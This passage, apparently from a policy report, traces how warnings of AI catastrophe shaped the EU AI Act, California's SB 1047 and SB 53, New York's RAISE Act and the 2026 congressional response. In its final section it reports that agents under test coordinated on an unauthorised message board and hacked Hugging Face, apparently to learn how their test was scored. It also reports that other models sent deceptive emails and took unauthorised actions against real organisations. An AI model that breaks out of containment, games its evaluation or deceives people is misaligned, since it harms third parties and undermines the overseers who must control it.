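Both are partly right, because they concern different things. The British institute passes the fourth check easily. It has kept working under three prime ministers and, according to Narayan, employs over a hundred technical experts. In November 2026 it briefed a prime minister from its own tests and research, which press coverage could not have done. Peters and Hogwood found that American agencies often survive the wave of concern that created them, and the British institute has also helped to start another wave.

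The institute does less well on the first check, because the government announced the taskforce that became the institute before the extinction statement and only weeks after the pause letter. But in April 2023 ministers presented the taskforce largely as a way to build British AI capability, and by November its main job was testing for danger. The institute passes the second check because Sunak quoted the extinction statement. With calmer coverage, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, and perhaps an AI summit, but it is hard to see why either would have concentrated on extreme risks. Private briefings from the companies might have had the same effect, so that focus can't be attributed to news coverage alone.

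The second reading explains the declarations better. They are talk, the first step on the outcome scale, and their content changed with the host. It also explains the missing bill, which ministers could drop with little political risk because few voters would notice. But there is little sign that people had turned against the warnings themselves. Starmer and Macron wanted investment, and Vance wanted American companies free of foreign rules. All three would have wanted these things even if nobody had mentioned extinction at Bletchley.

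On the third check, testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control closely matches the danger but comes with no power to act on the results. The institutes and the scientific report are on the second step of the scale, and the testing agreement and the Seoul commitments on the third. Sunak argued in 2023 that governments should understand AI before regulating it. Two years later, he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that the right thing was still "not to regulate", because companies were volunteering for tests. Within a year of that interview, one of those companies had reportedly withheld its newest model.

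## Binding laws in Europe and the US states, and the opposition to alarm

Unlike Britain, the European Union, California and New York have imposed legal duties on developers of frontier AI. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the alarm of 2023 began, but it added the duties for the most powerful models afterwards. The two state laws were motivated by concern about catastrophe from the start. Their governors accepted them only without a ban on dangerous releases, and technology companies and investors still spent millions of dollars fighting them.

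### What the alarm added to the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, set requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and leave most other software alone. A large language model has no single use, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. On 6 December 2022, the Council, which represents EU governments, adopted a text that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to a high-risk use. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have prompted the text. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for the Act to cover general-purpose systems since 2021, well before its pause letter.

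The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for separate duties on developers of foundation models. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. In December, negotiators settled on two tiers of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

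The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. That was probably low enough to cover GPT-4, which the American threshold was too high to cover. The Act's preamble gives examples of risks for regulators to watch for, including help with biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as bias. Neither the 2021 proposal nor the Council's 2022 text had a tier for dangers like these.

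ChatGPT alone would probably have led to the lower tier, since documentation and copyright were pressing questions whether or not anyone feared extinction. People who did fear it contributed more to the upper tier. The influence of news coverage on that tier is harder to judge, because negotiators also heard from lobbyists and scientific advisers and could draw on Biden's order, issued less than six weeks before their deal.

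The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A code of practice explains how to meet them, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, evaluate it, order changes and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers meet the minimum test for serious governance. One gap is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so people can dispute whether it covers incidents like those of July 2026.

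The Commission has been less firm about present harms. In November 2025, it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including those on hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the timetable for systemic-risk duties.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California's first bill, SB 1047, has the clearest link to the 2023 warnings of any measure that reached a governor or president. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and one of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. But this organisational link would have existed even if few newspapers had covered the statement.

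The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year. For a violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million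 for the cheapest model covered, and much more for the largest.

Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote a passage about models so advanced that nobody yet knows of them. The final version is less alarmist than that suggests. Its findings begin with medicine and wildfire forecasting, then mention weapons of mass destruction but not extinction.

Opponents of the California bill mostly talked about business. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). A Meta executive told lawmakers that it relied on standards that did not exist and endangered open-source models used by start-ups (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Brice (2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Some critics objected to the alarm itself. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained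 that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, and was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

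Newsom asked experts to study the question, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In July 2025, Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, around their advice. His office announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents. The law protects whistleblowers. It does not let the state block a release, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for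 most of these duties.

The plan is close to what companies had promised at the 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish such plans voluntarily, but not all of them report enough. The companies' promise, the third step of the outcome scale, thus became a binding rule in the state where many of them have their headquarters.

### New York starts strong and copies California

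In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she first proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions.

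| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
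| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In return, New York's legislators won an office within the state's financial regulator, which the amended law creates and funds through fees on developers. The office can write further rules, while California's law gives no agency such broad authority. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made that hire in September 2026, and that Hochul said the state could also require a "kill switch". *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law.

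### A quieter frame or weaker duties

SB 53's supporters presented it in less alarming terms. Governor Gavin Newsom's office promised innovation, public trust and "commonsense guardrails" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which does not use the word "catastrophic". Nirit Weiss-Blatt considers such changes a deliberate tactic. She writes in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that campaigners replaced talk of extinction with more palatable language about national security once politicians began to treat AI as an opportunity.

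Although the press release was quiet about catastrophe, the text of SB 53 is at least as explicit about the danger as SB 1047 was. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and the definition includes models that evade their developers' control. SB 53's findings also name loss of control, which SB 1047's findings did not.

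Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 don't explain his change of mind very well either. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 concentrates on the largest developers, since it covers only models above 10²⁶ operations and most of its duties fall only on companies with high revenues. Its requirements depend no more than SB 1047's did on whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. The expert group did answer his complaint about evidence, and it also made the policy partly his own. Otherwise, the biggest change was that developers no longer faced a ban on unsafe releases, a yearly audit or a penalty tied to the cost of training.

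New York comes close to a test of whether framing matters, because the bill's sponsors did not tone down their warnings. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) mentions bioweapons and quotes the International AI Safety Report on "society losing control" of AI. It also warns that the "policy window" for dealing with severe risks may soon close. Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to weaker duties. Evidence from only two states and two governors is thin, and California's example made New York's decision easier, but it suggests that the governors' decisions depended on the duties rather than the framing.

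Supporters of SB 53 gave similar reasons. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, praised it for requiring transparency without prescriptive technical rules, according to The Hill. A year later, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It added that Illinois had since passed a similar law.

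Legislators accepted a low standard to reach agreement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that they traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically required a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and not lie about it (Fortune, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without audits, the state has to learn of violations from reporters and whistleblowers.

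SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and Wiener called the narrowing of the law a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold, or the model has deceived its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust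 but Verify*, argues that how California now applies SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

### The case against alarm

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, wrote an influential law review article in 2013 about "technopanics", intense public reactions to a new technology that are out of proportion to its danger. Earlier examples concerned comic books and video games. Thierer argues that technopanics lead legislators to demand proof that an innovation is safe before anyone may use it. Weiss-Blatt applies the idea to AI. She describes a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "The End of Humanity". She also cites a *Guardian* journalist's report that his article on worst cases for AI drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

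Her readership figure shows a weakness in the content analyses described earlier, which count articles rather than readers. If catastrophe stories draw several times the usual audience, the public sees more of them than their small share of coverage suggests. But one pair of articles can't show how general the pattern is. Past panics are also weak evidence of whether a particular warning is true. People exaggerated the danger of comic books and underestimated that of leaded petrol, and telling such cases apart requires evidence about the technology itself.

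A second criticism is that alarm serves the companies. A warning that AI could end the world implies that the product is immensely powerful, and expensive safety rules may keep smaller rivals out of the market, which economists call regulatory capture. This suspicion had some basis in 2023, when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, but it fits the later record badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although it exempted small developers. OpenAI also opposed the weaker SB 53, which applies mainly to firms with more than $500 million in revenue and so would be of little use as a barrier against start-ups. The capture theory better explains which rules companies accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required little more than Anthropic and its main competitors had already promised to do.

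Weiss-Blatt also argues that a small network paid for the alarm. She names three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. She asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. This is reasonable, and readers of stories about SB 1047 would have benefited from knowing about the bill's sponsor. But a warning can be true even if donors funded it, and Geoffrey Hinton left a well-paid job to give his. Reporters would also need to ask the same questions about the investors who paid for the campaign against the bill.

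The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful objection in 2024, arguing that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable record or theory for extinction by AI. Estimates therefore rest on the judgement of forecasters, whose skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event without precedent. In one forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at about 0.4 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

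Bareis and colleagues reach a similar verdict on the academic literature. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would become unavoidable. Much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, so their sample may not contain the best arguments, a limitation they partly acknowledge.

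This objection counts heavily against any law that depends on an estimate of the risk, such as a rule that weighs the expected deaths from AI against its benefits. The laws discussed here instead set a threshold based on computing power and require developers to look for specific abilities. Those requirements would be sensible whether the chance of disaster was 3 percent or 0.4 percent. Unreliable estimates also can't show that the risk is negligible. Of all the arguments against alarm, this one did most to improve policy, because it leads to rules that produce evidence. Newsom asked for evidence in his veto message, and SB 53 requires companies to publish some of the evidence they have.

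Finally, many opponents say that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. This argument is stronger against some rules than others. American companies could lose a real advantage under a moratorium or a licence that took a year to obtain, but publishing a safety plan costs almost nothing compared with a $100 million training run. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 they have had to put many public chatbots through a security review, although those rules largely concern political content. A country also gains nothing by being first to build a system that it can't control. Those who warn about China usually doubt that such a system is likely, so the underlying disagreement is about the risk.

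### From argument to federal policy

Vice President JD Vance combined several of these arguments at the Paris summit in February 2025. He told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that governments should be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules. Critics of big technology companies had also made the last of these, the capture argument, but Vance used it to support a policy those companies mostly wanted.

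In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said that differing state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Much of the resistance came from Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about children's safety online and about AI copying musicians' voices. Concern about present harms therefore helped protect the states' power to pass laws against catastrophic harms.

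On 11 December, President Trump instead issued an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to do so. Both states' laws were still in force at that point.

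Industry money also moved from the states to Washington. The RAISE Act's sponsors, who were not neutral sources, said technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Legislators could previously expect few voters to notice a vote on AI, but after this spending, anyone who sponsored a safety bill also had to expect a well-funded opponent.

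### Whether alarm caused the opposition

Quieter bills and bills about other harms met no less resistance from the industry, which suggests that talk of extinction was not what provoked it. Companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, even though its supporters had presented it as a transparency measure.

Colorado is a better comparison, because its 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, not with catastrophe. Legislators have since replaced it with a much lighter version, and in April 2026 a magistrate judge barred the state from taking enforcement action over alleged violations while Elon Musk's company xAI seeks an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Trump's December order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of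 a harmful state law. In Europe, too, the Commission proposed to delay the rules on present harms.

The timing also suggests commercial interest. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category. The lobbying took place before the release of ChatGPT, the open letters and the extinction statement, when few newspapers were writing about AI catastrophe.

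Companies and investors would therefore almost certainly have fought binding rules even without the alarm. The alarm changed who joined them and which arguments they could use. It gave Lofgren a reason to oppose a fellow Democrat's bill on behalf of people AI was already harming, and it gave Vance a caricature of safety policy to reject. Academics and open-source developers with no stake in the largest companies also distrusted a bill whose sponsors had warned of extinction. These allies may have made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047, but he had accepted the warning when he rejected the bill, so a calmer campaign for the same duties would probably also have failed.

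## The 2026 incidents and resignations, and what Congress did

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By early September, no congressional committee was preparing a hearing on the break-in. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and within three days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI, but the bills before it were much stronger than those of the summer. California and the European Commission were also taking action against the companies over the incidents.

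### A summer without a hearing

OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of the agents, which were AI models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot".

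Other disclosures followed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another. In August, Meta became the third large developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that a model had breached another organisation's systems during a test. The contractor running Meta's test blamed a faulty set-up and said the model had not escaped. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails, but it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. These cases are uneven evidence that developers can't contain their models, because some of them mainly show careless testing.

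The break-in comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than any open letter, because it was sudden and had an identifiable victim. But few voters use Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and the public learned the details over several weeks. Experts also disagreed about what it meant. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the affair "another Covid hoax".

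Both remarks appear in Irwin (2026), *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. The article came out four days before Coxon's post, which makes it the most useful source for judging the incident's effect by itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan had each asked for hearings on the hack, and 20 representatives had signed a letter to the Speaker of the House. A congressional aide said the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and the House had one week of business left before the November elections. Irwin asked around Congress whether anyone would respond to the incidents and got polite dismissals.

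Congress had plenty of proposals. In the first week of June, before the break-in, President Trump signed his order on early government access to new models, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, and Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Over the summer, committees passed 11 AI bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

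### The employees' letter and the resignation

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government in a letter to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts at least five prominent resignations or collective statements about safety since 2023: the letter and the departures of Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma.

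Coxon was less senior than most of these people. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. A reporter who had spoken to him said in a television interview carried by TPT that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He gave up his shares when he left.

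He wrote in his 8 September post that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Washington Times (2026), he added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press while expressing fear in private. The Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), also describes more ordinary complaints, about unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do.

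Three Anthropic employees then agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

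The story soon spread beyond the technology press. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that doubted the warning, lists *Variety*, *Time* and NBC News among those that ran it, and Coxon appeared on Fox News the day after his post. By the end of the month, CNN was reporting on parents who wondered whether their children would live to grow up (Shammas 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*).

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left readers anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon did say on Fox that countries had to cooperate and that development had to slow down, but those are goals rather than measures. A legislator who agreed with him still had to decide which bill to support.

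### Why this warning spread

| Warning | Views on the platform X | Recent AI break-in in the news? | Public opinion on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | Little organised opposition |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | No | Turning against them |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Not a single post | Yes | Majority opposed |
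| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | Yes | Majority opposed |

Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's. View counts record how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it, and these counts cover different periods, but neither problem could explain such a large gap. Lichtenberg notes that the argument was hardly new.

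One difference is that AI agents had by then done something alarming. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, argues that coverage of the Hugging Face attack prepared people for the message, and neither Leike nor Sharma had such an event to point to. But the employees' letter also came after the attack, from many more people of much higher rank, and had far less effect. The attack may therefore have been necessary, but it wasn't sufficient, at least not in July.

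Opposition to data centres is a weak explanation for the same reason. Polls found that it became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict new projects. That could help explain why Sharma's post, which came just as opinion was turning, did less well, but not why the July letter also did. The opposition also had much to do with electricity prices, which worried 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey, and people worried about their bills aren't necessarily worried about extinction. Still, people who already distrusted the companies would have been more inclined to believe the worst of them.

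Confirmation from colleagues is a more likely explanation for the spread. Hubinger had replied by early the next morning, soon enough for the reply to have contributed to it as well as resulted from it. Reporters usually have to balance a departing employee's accusation against a denial, but here some of the company's own safety researchers said the accusation was true, and one of them gave a number. The July letter's signatories had also confirmed something, but they used policy language, such as "deliberately pacing" development, that few people would send to a relative. Coxon's statement was easier to pass on because it said plainly who might die and by when.

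The speed at which the post spread is consistent with an availability cascade, in which each repetition of a claim makes it seem more plausible. Almost any other explanation of a very popular post would also fit, so this one is hard to test. The idea is still a useful reminder that a cascade can start partly by accident. If a few accounts with large followings had been offline on 8 September, the post might have reached only five million people and been remembered only by specialists.

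Some opponents suspected a paid campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did describe a funded effort to spread such warnings in April, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Obsolete replies that no campaign can buy 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. The timing supports that reply, because donors were already paying for such work before the July letter.

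Years of lobbying mattered more for what happened next in Washington. Campaigners had already got bills drafted and members briefed, so Congress had proposals ready to consider. But lobbying for regulation had achieved little without public attention. *Generative Influence*, an analysis of five years of lobbying records by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Congress had still not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026.

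Several of these causes probably combined. The incidents made the claim believable, people already disliked the industry, and Coxon and his colleagues described the danger in words that were easy to repeat. Because these causes coincided only once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Congress in its last week before the election

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell" and said that legislation on catastrophic risks was being drafted. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) names John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat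 Amy Klobuchar as Cruz's partners.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the post got three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. That overstates the change, since Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already produced a joint framework in 2023. But the majority leader's involvement was new, and it mattered because he helps decide what the Senate votes on.

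Several of the proposals in the news that week predated the post. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the post (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March, before the hack, he had already proposed a halt to data-centre construction, partly for the "safety of humanity" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

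The ban bill would stop all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is close to what Coxon feared. The second is much wider and covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could argue for years about whether an existing model already meets this second definition. On the day of the announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the far milder Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a request for voluntary guidelines on using agents safely.

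Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill the two senators had introduced the previous year, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which said that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any doubt about the damage they could do. The senators used an opportunity that Coxon had created, but they based their argument on the break-in.

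None of this led to a vote on frontier AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". The only related bill he planned to bring to the floor that week was about data centres, and the House then left for six weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites an Associated Press canvass in which members of both parties said that no AI bill would advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the unfinished budget and other business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

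The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring extreme predictions to the lawmaker's office usually undermine "their credibility". This is direct evidence that alarm can backfire, though it comes from one person. Yet the same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, which Senator Ruben Gallego and others were promoting, because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject. People who dismissed the warning could therefore still vote for a committee that it had helped to put on the agenda. Some members disliked the proposal because they feared their own committees would lose jurisdiction.

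Solender also points out that big bipartisan laws tend to follow crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that Congress passed after the start of the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Congress passed those laws ten to nineteen months after the attack, so the absence of an AI law three months after Coxon's post shows very little.

### The White House: from "hoax" to an accord

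The administration had a policy on frontier models before either the incident or the resignation. Trump's June order asked companies to let the government assess models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. On 4 August, officials met the main developers and settled how the assessments would work, but did not publish the terms. Nolan reports that the arrangement is voluntary, covers closed models with advanced abilities that pose a national security risk, and apparently excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

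The framework drew criticism from opposite sides. Adam Thierer, the analyst who wrote about technopanics, called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Trahan said that oversight belonged in a civilian agency. In a letter dated 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework.

The president's first response to the September warnings was hostile. He wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and then that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay saying that developers must slow down, and that each should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed, although Altman later explained that he meant slower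 progress, not a stop.

Some of Trump's allies objected that if the executives meant what they said, they had no reason to wait for the government. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes this objection at length. Sacks told the executives to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop before asking the government for rules.

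A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, citing their leaders' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit, a direct result of the warnings, may well fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

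The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the fears as anxiety about change and data centres, expressed in "well-crafted tweets". He was not a neutral judge of statements by Anthropic's staff, because his department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued over the label.

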